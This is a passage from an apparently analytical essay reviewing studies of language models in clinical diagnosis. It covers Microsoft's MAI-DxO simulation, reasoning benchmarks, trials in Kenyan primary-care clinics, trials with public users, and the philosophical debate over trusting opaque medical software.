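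The formula treats all diseases alike, but doctors would test first for the least likely of the three if it could kill within hours. When to stop gathering information also depends on the treatment that would follow. Being 80% sure may be enough to prescribe a cheap, safe antibiotic, but it isn't enough to remove an organ.

### An early test on hospital records

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, Hager and colleagues (2024) tested this loop on the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four common causes of abdominal pain: appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder, or inflamed pouches in the colon. The models, built on Meta's Llama 2, had to request examination findings, lab results and scans.

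The language models diagnosed patients less accurately than physicians did even when given all the information, and their accuracy fell further when they had to ask for it. They often ignored treatment guidelines and misread lab results. Their diagnoses also changed with the order in which they received the same facts, which is a clear failure of reasoning because the order had no bearing on the patient's condition.

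Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The design is still useful because testing a model on the same patients both ways shows how much of its error comes from gathering information and how much remains when it has all the information.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft AI built a harder test from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases are from the same series of puzzling cases that Brodeur and colleagues used, but the doctor or model starts with only two or three sentences. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and hasn't improved on antibiotics.

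The doctor or model can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis. Another language model, o4-mini, acts as a gatekeeper. It has the whole case file but reveals a finding only in response to a suitable request. For example, it would refuse an order for "blood work" as too vague but would answer a request for a complete blood count.

In early trials, doctors and models often ordered tests that the published case didn't mention. The gatekeeper at first replied that the result was not available, which hinted that they were on the wrong track. Microsoft therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possibly problematic, but decided that none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

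A third model, o3, scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. Scores of 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that treatment would stay much the same. Physicians independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3's verdict on five, mostly because they thought it was too strict. This close agreement is reassuring because o3 was also one of the models being tested.

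To discourage doctors and models from ordering every test, the simulation tracked the total cost of visits and tests. Each visit cost $300, however many questions it included, and software matched each test to a price list from a large US health system. Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for other burdens such as delay and discomfort, though a cheap test can be more painful than an expensive scan.

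### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a set of instructions and software that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Another chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then debates and either asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

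The same model plays every role, so the roles change how it uses its medical knowledge without adding to it. In one published case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suggested a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes from the first round. In response to its question about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and the case cost $795.

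DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes another case from the later peer-reviewed paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that fell out. On its own, GPT-5 ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, then ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. GPT-5 surely has the knowledge to recognise scurvy, so it probably failed because it overlooked clues or didn't request the right information.

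But the team chose these examples. Across all 304 cases, the panel raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, or by about ten cases, which was not statistically significant. The cost of testing fell by a statistically significant 40%, so the panel's main benefit for a strong model in 2025 was that it ordered fewer tests. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

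### Twenty-one doctors without a search engine

The table shows the 2025 results. The last column divides the average cost by the accuracy.

| | Right diagnosis | Average cost per case | Cost per right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | $5,600 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
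| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system was right more than four times as often as experienced physicians. The arithmetic is correct, but the physicians worked under unusual conditions. The team barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the cases are on the internet and they could have looked up the answers. They couldn't consult colleagues either.

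Of the 21 doctors, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. A family doctor would refer many of these patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of such cases. The doctors had no time limit, but the team asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Some may have stopped earlier than they would with a real patient.

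Still, the restrictions don't explain why GPT-4o, an ordinary 2024 model with no panel, did better than the best doctor, who got 41% right. It had no internet access either, only what it had learned in training. The most likely reason is its breadth of knowledge. Nori and colleagues suggest the same when they describe these models as combining a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and range tends to improve with scale.

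Memorisation could also have helped the models. The team set aside the 56 most recent cases until the design was final, and most of these were published after the models' training data ended. The models did slightly better on them than on the rest. The doctors saw only those 56 cases, so the table, if anything, understates the gap.

### The peer-reviewed version

*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, with a fairer comparison. Physicians who could use textbooks and online references solved 36% of the complex cases, physicians without them solved 22%, and MAI-DxO solved 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The headline claim shrank as a result, and Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

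References therefore raised the doctors' score by about 14 points and left a gap of 47 points. Some doctors could have found the published cases online, but since they scored only 36%, they can't have done so often.

The 2025 cases were all chosen for their difficulty, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The *Science* paper adds a set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. This 33-point lead is smaller than on the difficult cases, as expected if part of the system's advantage comes from knowing rare diseases. False alarms remain a concern because a system that has only handled cases of sick people may keep ordering tests for a healthy person until it finds something.

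The models had also changed. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the study's data suggest that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. This supports buying a better model before writing elaborate instructions for it. It doesn't show that bigger models are better, because OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models. The *New England Journal* cases are also older than some of the newer models, so memorisation is harder to rule out than it was in 2025.

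The developers of MAI-DxO designed the test, ran it and reported the results, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Peer review doesn't remove that conflict of interest. A replication by researchers with no financial stake, using cases Microsoft has never seen, would be more useful than another few points of accuracy.

### Whether models narrow the list too early

A model's final answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) scored each stage of clinical reasoning separately. The researchers are affiliated with universities and hospitals, not with any of the companies whose models they tested. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moves from the differential diagnosis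 through tests and the final diagnosis to management. The text supplies the history, examination findings and lab results, so the models didn't have to gather this information before making decisions.

Models almost always did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

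*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, takes nearly the opposite view and recommends language models for creating and ranking differential diagnoses, especially when a doctor is stuck. Much of the disagreement may come from scoring. Rao and colleagues' questions ask for all the options that apply, and an answer passes only if it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right with probability

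0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

and fails 83% of such questions. A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so it escapes this penalty.

Differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage when measured by overall accuracy, which is more forgiving. This measure apparently gave partial credit, because the models scored between 81% and 90%, far too high if they were failing most of a whole category outright. Their accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses. The weakness looks real, but much milder than the failure rate suggests.

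It is less clear that the weakness is narrowing the diagnosis too early. A list fails if it omits a serious disease, but also for the opposite fault of including one disease too many. On the Bond scale that Brodeur and colleagues used, extra diagnoses carry no penalty, and o1-preview did very well. A model that writes long, inclusive lists could therefore do well on the Bond scale and fail the other test without settling on an answer too soon. Counting omissions and additions separately would settle whether early narrowing is the problem.

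Rao and colleagues also combined the five question types into one number, the PrIME-LLM score. They plotted a model's accuracy on each type along five spokes, joined the points, and divided the area by that of a perfect model. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the plot, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

The formula multiplies accuracies together, so a model with 80% accuracy on every question type scores 0.64. This spreads the scores out more than ordinary accuracy does, from about 0.64 to 0.78. The new measure ranks the models almost identically to ordinary accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.98), so it adds little information about which model is better. Oddly, it also depends on how the question types are arranged on the plot. A model that scores 50% on two types and 100% on the other three gets 0.65 if the weak types are neighbours and 0.60 if they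 aren't.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76, against 0.67 for the rest, even though the team left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the reasoning models' scores. Those models also tended to be newer, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to reasoning training.

Most of the models' sizes are undisclosed, so there is little evidence about the effect of size. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both sold as small, fast models, scored lowest, but Gemini 3.0 Flash was in the leading group with Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described at release as its largest chat model, was also in that group, although it wasn't trained as a reasoning model. Size probably helps here, but a newer generation can make up for being smaller.

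An 80% failure rate can't show that a model is worse than a doctor at listing possibilities, because no doctors answered the questions and nobody knows how many would have ticked exactly the right boxes. Rao and colleagues say that their study wasn't designed for comparison with people. Even so, their warning against unsupervised use with patients may well be right.

### Changing one's mind by the right amount

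Medical schools have a test for how well students revise a judgement. In a script concordance test, the student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns one more fact and says how much it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Experts answer the same questions, and they needn't agree. The credit for an answer is

credit = experts who chose this answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

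If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2025) tested ten language models on 750 such questions. The best, o3, scored about 68%. Models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The models chose extreme answers too often and rarely rated a new fact as making no difference. Some reasoning models scored lower than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

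This points to a failure of judgement, since each question supplies everything the model needs. It also fits GPT-4's error on the stress test, where it treated a weak result as almost conclusive. MedEinst found what looks like the opposite error, with GPT-5 repeating its first diagnosis in about half of the cases where the decisive findings had changed. Those were separate cases, so the model was giving too little weight to the second patient's decisive findings rather than failing to revise an opinion. A model can overreact to a fact presented on its own and still overlook that fact in a page of text.

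The expert answers are only a reference point and can be wrong. Doctors also overestimated the value of the stress test, so a model that agreed with a panel of them would have made the same error.

### Advice that could do harm

A model can name the right disease and still recommend something dangerous. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Experts rated over 4,000 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, and the study checked which of these actions each model recommended. The worst-performing models gave advice that could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. About three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or treatment the patient needed.

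Models with greater general ability tended to be safer. The correlation between a model's safety and its scores on other tests was between 0.61 and 0.64, so those scores could account for roughly 40% of the variation in safety (the correlation squared). A hospital that picks the model with the best exam results will probably get a safer one than average, but it could still get one that is less safe. The best models did better on safety than generalist physicians.

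Omissions also occur in live use. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, examined nearly 1,500 outputs that a model produced from clinicians' notes. It rated the reasoning about alternative diagnoses as strong in 83% and partial or incomplete in 15%. Another 24 outputs (1.6%) had major gaps or misleading information. In one of these, the model didn't suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Such pain can come from a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal.

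A missing test is easy to overlook because everything in the answer may be correct. A doctor can check every line of the model's reasoning and still not notice the omission. Penalizing long lists would make some of the comparisons with physicians fairer, but it could make this problem worse if it trained models to leave out a cheap test that rules out a dangerous condition.

### When the record doesn't contain the answer

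In MR-Bench, a test by Ren and colleagues, models use real records to identify a missing medication or the procedures performed. The answer key contains what happened, which isn't always the only good decision, so some of GPT-5's errors may have been reasonable choices. A doctor may have picked one drug over another because of something the patient said, or because the pharmacy had run out, and never recorded the reason.

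*ER-Reason* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by using notes from nearly 4,000 emergency patients. It follows each visit from arrival to the decision to admit or discharge, and for some patients it includes doctors' written explanations of their reasoning. The models' reasoning differed from the doctors'. Comparing reasoning is more informative than comparing final answers, though two sound doctors can reason differently about the same patient.

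A simple experiment could show why models miss many diagnoses. Researchers would give the model the finding it hadn't asked about and run the case again. If the model then gets the diagnosis right, it failed the first time because it had asked the wrong questions. If it still fails, either it can't use the finding or the answer key is wrong, and a few specialists who haven't seen the key can usually tell which. In the scurvy case, researchers would tell GPT-5 about the bypass and the diet and check whether its diagnosis changed.

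Even the best simulations make it too easy to get clear, reliable information from a patient. Microsoft's gatekeeper replies at once, in clinical language, from a file written after the diagnosis was known. Real patients forget, get dates wrong, or leave out a trip because their partner is in the waiting room, and an experienced doctor notices when they hesitate. Nori and colleagues deliberately excluded these difficulties and treated the gatekeeper as a fully reliable source about the patient.

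Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversations, comes from a line of research that also scores how models talk to patients. In June 2026, *Nature* published a comparison of AMIE with 21 primary care doctors. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026), AMIE matched the doctors at reasoning about how to manage a disease and did better at choosing precise tests and treatments, but the researchers thought it needed more study before it could be used in care. The comparison used prepared scenarios, and Google ran the research.

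For their next study, Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center plan to have real patients in the emergency department's waiting room talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft gave no start date. The system's task will be triage, or deciding who needs to be seen first. Panthagani's point about o1 applies here too, so average diagnostic accuracy will matter less than how many urgent patients the system gives a low priority, and whether it asked them the question that would have raised their priority.

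## What happens when clinicians and patients use the models

In most comparisons with physicians, the model works alone on a text that someone has prepared. In a clinic or at home, a person decides what to tell the model and whether to act on its answer. That person can leave out an important fact, ignore good advice or accept bad advice, but can also catch the model's mistakes.

Suppose a doctor gets 70 of 100 cases right without help and a model gets 90 right. If their errors are independent, both are right in 63 cases, only the model in 27, only the doctor in 7 and neither in 3. If the doctor accepts a share a of the good advice in those 27 cases, and a share b of the bad advice in those 7, then

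cases right = 63 + 27a + 7(1 − b)

| How the doctor treats advice | a | b | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Accepts a third of it, good or bad | 0.33 | 0.33 | 77 |
| Accepts all of it | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Accepts most good advice and little bad advice | 0.9 | 0.3 | 92 |

A stronger model raises the highest possible score but leaves the doctor less to contribute. If the model got 97 cases right, even a doctor who never accepted bad advice would have to accept about 93% of the good advice to match it.

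### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). At the end of 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases, which Brodeur and colleagues later gave to o1-preview. All the physicians could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps.

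Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave physicians with GPT-4 a median score of 76% and physicians without it 74%. The estimated benefit was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Most of the model's advantage therefore disappeared when doctors used it, but the trial didn't measure why. The doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to a first impression, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that these explanations are untested. Lack of practice is a plausible explanation, since 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a model at most once before and the researchers gave them no training. By contrast, the researchers had refined the prompt they used when they ran GPT-4 alone.

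Part of the gap may also come from the answer form, where each correct finding listed for or against a diagnosis earned points. A model can fill in every box in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave some blank. GPT-4's own score is uncertain because it comes from three attempts at only six cases.

The same group's trial on management, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a more favourable result. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through the five cases later given to o1-preview. The median score was 41% for physicians with GPT-4, 34% for physicians without it, and 42% for GPT-4 alone.

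In one trial, doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but no better than GPT-4 did by itself. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) presents this as a success for cooperation, but the trial gives no sign that the doctors added anything to GPT-4's answers.

Doctors using GPT-4 gained almost all of its small advantage in management but almost none of its large advantage in diagnosis. One possible reason is that a management answer can include many separate suggestions, so a doctor can add one without giving up any of their own, whereas accepting a suggested diagnosis can mean giving up the one they already have in mind. The marking scheme may also have contributed, since it doesn't penalise needless suggestions.

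### People judging their own symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. About three quarters had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or their own knowledge.

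When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of attempts, while their users did so in less than 44.2%, about as often as the control group.

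| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per user's final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

The table shows two losses. On average, a relevant condition came up in only 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of attempts by the models alone, probably largely because the models had less information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16, whereas a doctor would have asked about them.

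The second loss came after the model had answered, when users chose among its suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

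The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Other users noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

The models' scores on exam questions did not predict any of these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. They also tried replacing the users with language models that played patients, but these did better than real people, and their results on each scenario were a poor guide to how real people would do. That is a reason for caution about Microsoft's diagnostic simulation, in which a language model supplies the patient's information.

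The trial's main weakness is that its participants weren't ill. They earned £2.25 and took their symptoms from a written description. Someone with a real headache may describe it better, or may panic and describe it worse. The three models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better.

### An automatic check in Kenyan clinics

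Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. They had to ask its first GPT-based assistant for advice, and used it in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a new version called AI Consult, which runs automatically. GPT-4o reads the notes as the clinician completes each part and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

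From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, in a study that covered almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. In the main part of the study, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which means they avoided one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Those figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool still had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it.

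In the first month, the benefit had been much smaller, at 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and either result could have been due to chance. Many clinicians weren't acting on the warnings. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could count the warnings they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red signal unresolved. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

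The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a better model can't explain the larger benefit. But Penda also adjusted the prompts during the first month and didn't assign the coaching at random, so the effect of coaching alone is unknown.

Part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details, clinicians who had it wrote longer notes, and the raters saw only the notes. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%, but raters can mistake a question the clinician didn't record for one the clinician didn't ask. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately well on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

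Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, but only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their other responses are a poor guide to the quality of care. For example, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group had got the treatment they wanted.

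### A trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, and again used GPT-4o. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

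The two comparisons point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. If treatment fails more often there for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted analysis is more trustworthy. Its best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have made no difference.

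The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is defensible because experts who read 2,000 sets of notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. But the trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The tool cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

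The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%. Ignoring good advice was therefore a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians were given no extra incentives to use the tool.

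Some of the ignored advice could have mattered a great deal. In the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had produced several red warnings, though the clinician may never have seen them because warnings didn't display reliably at that stage. When clinicians do respond, the tool can help them find problems they would have missed. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who says it helped her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

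The trial is too small to detect effects on deaths or hospital admissions, which were rare, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The control group may also have benefited indirectly, since clinicians in both groups worked side by side. The trial started four days after the earlier study ended, so some control clinicians may already have learned from the tool.

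### Faster diagnoses and too much confidence

In ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, the main problem seems to have been that physicians accepted bad advice. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, diagnostic software built on a language model and certified for medical use in the European Union. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three patients from published case reports, half of the physicians with the software and half with their usual resources. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, and all three diseases are uncommon.

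Physicians with Prof. Valmed put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases and took 94 seconds per case, while those without it did so in 35.0% of cases and took 206 seconds. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the two groups' diagnoses before consulting anything were right in 22.2% and 23.3% of cases. The software therefore seems to have helped about as much as an ordinary search, in less than half the time. That would be useful to a busy doctor if the result holds for ordinary patients.

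Prof. Valmed also scored 33.3% when it worked alone, so it had no advantage to offer the doctors in ALLIANCE, whereas doctors in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial failed to use the model's large advantage. With only three cases, Prof. Valmed's score could mean that it always solved one of them and never the other two. ALLIANCE therefore gives little information about how doctors would do with a stronger system.

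With the software, physicians' average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. The researchers reported substantial over-reliance, meaning that physicians followed the software when it was wrong, and found that they seldom rejected it when it was right. The control group was also overconfident, so the software didn't create their overconfidence. About two thirds of its users called the software trustworthy, although it was wrong two times out of three.

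An earlier trial in the same specialty had much better results. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for students without the model. They may have used the extra time to check the model's suggestions. But beginners also have more to gain from any help, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

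Relying on a model for years could also weaken the skills clinicians need to catch its mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found signs of lost skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. The study was observational and involved a visual task, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

Korom and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from the first Kenyan study that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before AI Consult pointed them out. Over about ten weeks, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal on some part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, and hardly changed among the others. But those with the tool may partly have learned to write notes that it wouldn't flag. They also still had the tool, so the drop doesn't show how they would do without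 it. To find out, Penda could switch it off for some of them after a year and have physicians examine the same patients independently.

### Whether a stronger model helps its users more

In the trials that measured both a model's own performance and how much it helped people, models with a larger advantage over unaided people did not tend to bring larger gains. This suggests that a model's own ability does not determine how much it helps.

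| Model and task | Model's lead over people without it | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, diagnosis by doctors | 16 points | 2 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-4, management by doctors | 8 points | 7 points |
| Prof. Valmed, diagnosis by doctors | −2 points | −2 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-4o, choice of action by the public | about 22 points | No clear gain |

These tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but Bean and colleagues compared three models on the same task. GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 when tested without users, but neither model's users did better than the control group. Command R+ was the most likely to mention a relevant condition in conversation, but its users listed the fewest.

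These trials don't show whether a stronger model makes its users perform better. Nearly all of them used GPT-4, GPT-4o or models of similar age, and none gave clinicians an older and a newer model under the same conditions. A model that asked better questions could reduce how much information is lost at the start of a conversation, and one that was wrong less often would make over-reliance less harmful. A model too weak to beat a search engine, as Prof. Valmed was in ALLIANCE, would help little even if people used it well.

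There is better evidence that how clinicians work with the models matters. In routine care, the clearest gains came when the software read the notes automatically and interrupted only for serious problems, and when managers encouraged clinicians to respond. Even then, the gains were in the quality of recorded decisions, and the later trial did not show that patients recovered more often. Built-in instructions can also spare doctors from writing good prompts themselves, and *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) takes this approach with a custom version of GPT-4. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the format of GPT-4's explanations also affected how well physicians diagnosed medical images.

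A stronger model can also be less suitable for a clinic if it is slower. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, which it judged more important than the better answers of slower reasoning models. Even an excellent warning is awkward to act on once the clinician has explained the plan and sent the patient to the pharmacy.

AI Consult can run on any model, so Penda could test the effect of a stronger one directly. It would randomly give half its clinicians GPT-4o and the other half a model from 2026, keep the training and response times the same, and compare how the two groups' patients do.

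## Whether clinical trust requires genuine reasoning

A hospital can test a model thoroughly and still not know how it reaches its answers. Philosophers of medicine were debating whether this matters before language models reached clinics. One side thinks proven reliability is enough. The other also wants to know the mechanism, because knowing it helps predict whether the model will be reliable for unfamiliar patients, and because clinicians need to be able to contest its advice.

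### The case for reliability alone

Doctors use many treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone worked out how it acts, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. If a trial is better evidence for a drug than a plausible mechanism, it could also be better evidence for software than an account of how the software reasons. Rejecting a more accurate program because it is opaque would then leave some patients without a correct diagnosis.

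Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this view under the name computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a program's output if the program usually gives trustworthy results. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability could come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that they aren't artefacts of the model, looking at its track record, and consulting experts.

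Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't solve the problem of opacity. If a second program shows which features of a mole led the first one to classify it as cancer, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which is just as opaque. A chain of thought has the same problem, since the experiments with planted hints showed that it can leave out what produced the answer. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as one more sign of reliability, as long as nobody treats it as sufficient.

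They accept that reliability can differ between hospitals, and give the example of Watson for Oncology, a cancer advice system, in New York and Copenhagen. They also accept that a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will try to keep the baby safe by giving antibiotics at once, and others by waiting for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this argument compelling but "still see reasons for fear". Their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, begins with the gap between justified belief and justified action.

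A good track record justifies less trust in a language model than in a drug. Lithium is the same compound in every pharmacy and has a short list of uses. Doctors monitor its level with blood tests because an effective dose is close to a toxic one. People can ask a language model almost anything, and its developer can replace it overnight, so the track record may belong to a model that no longer exists.

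### The case for knowing the mechanism

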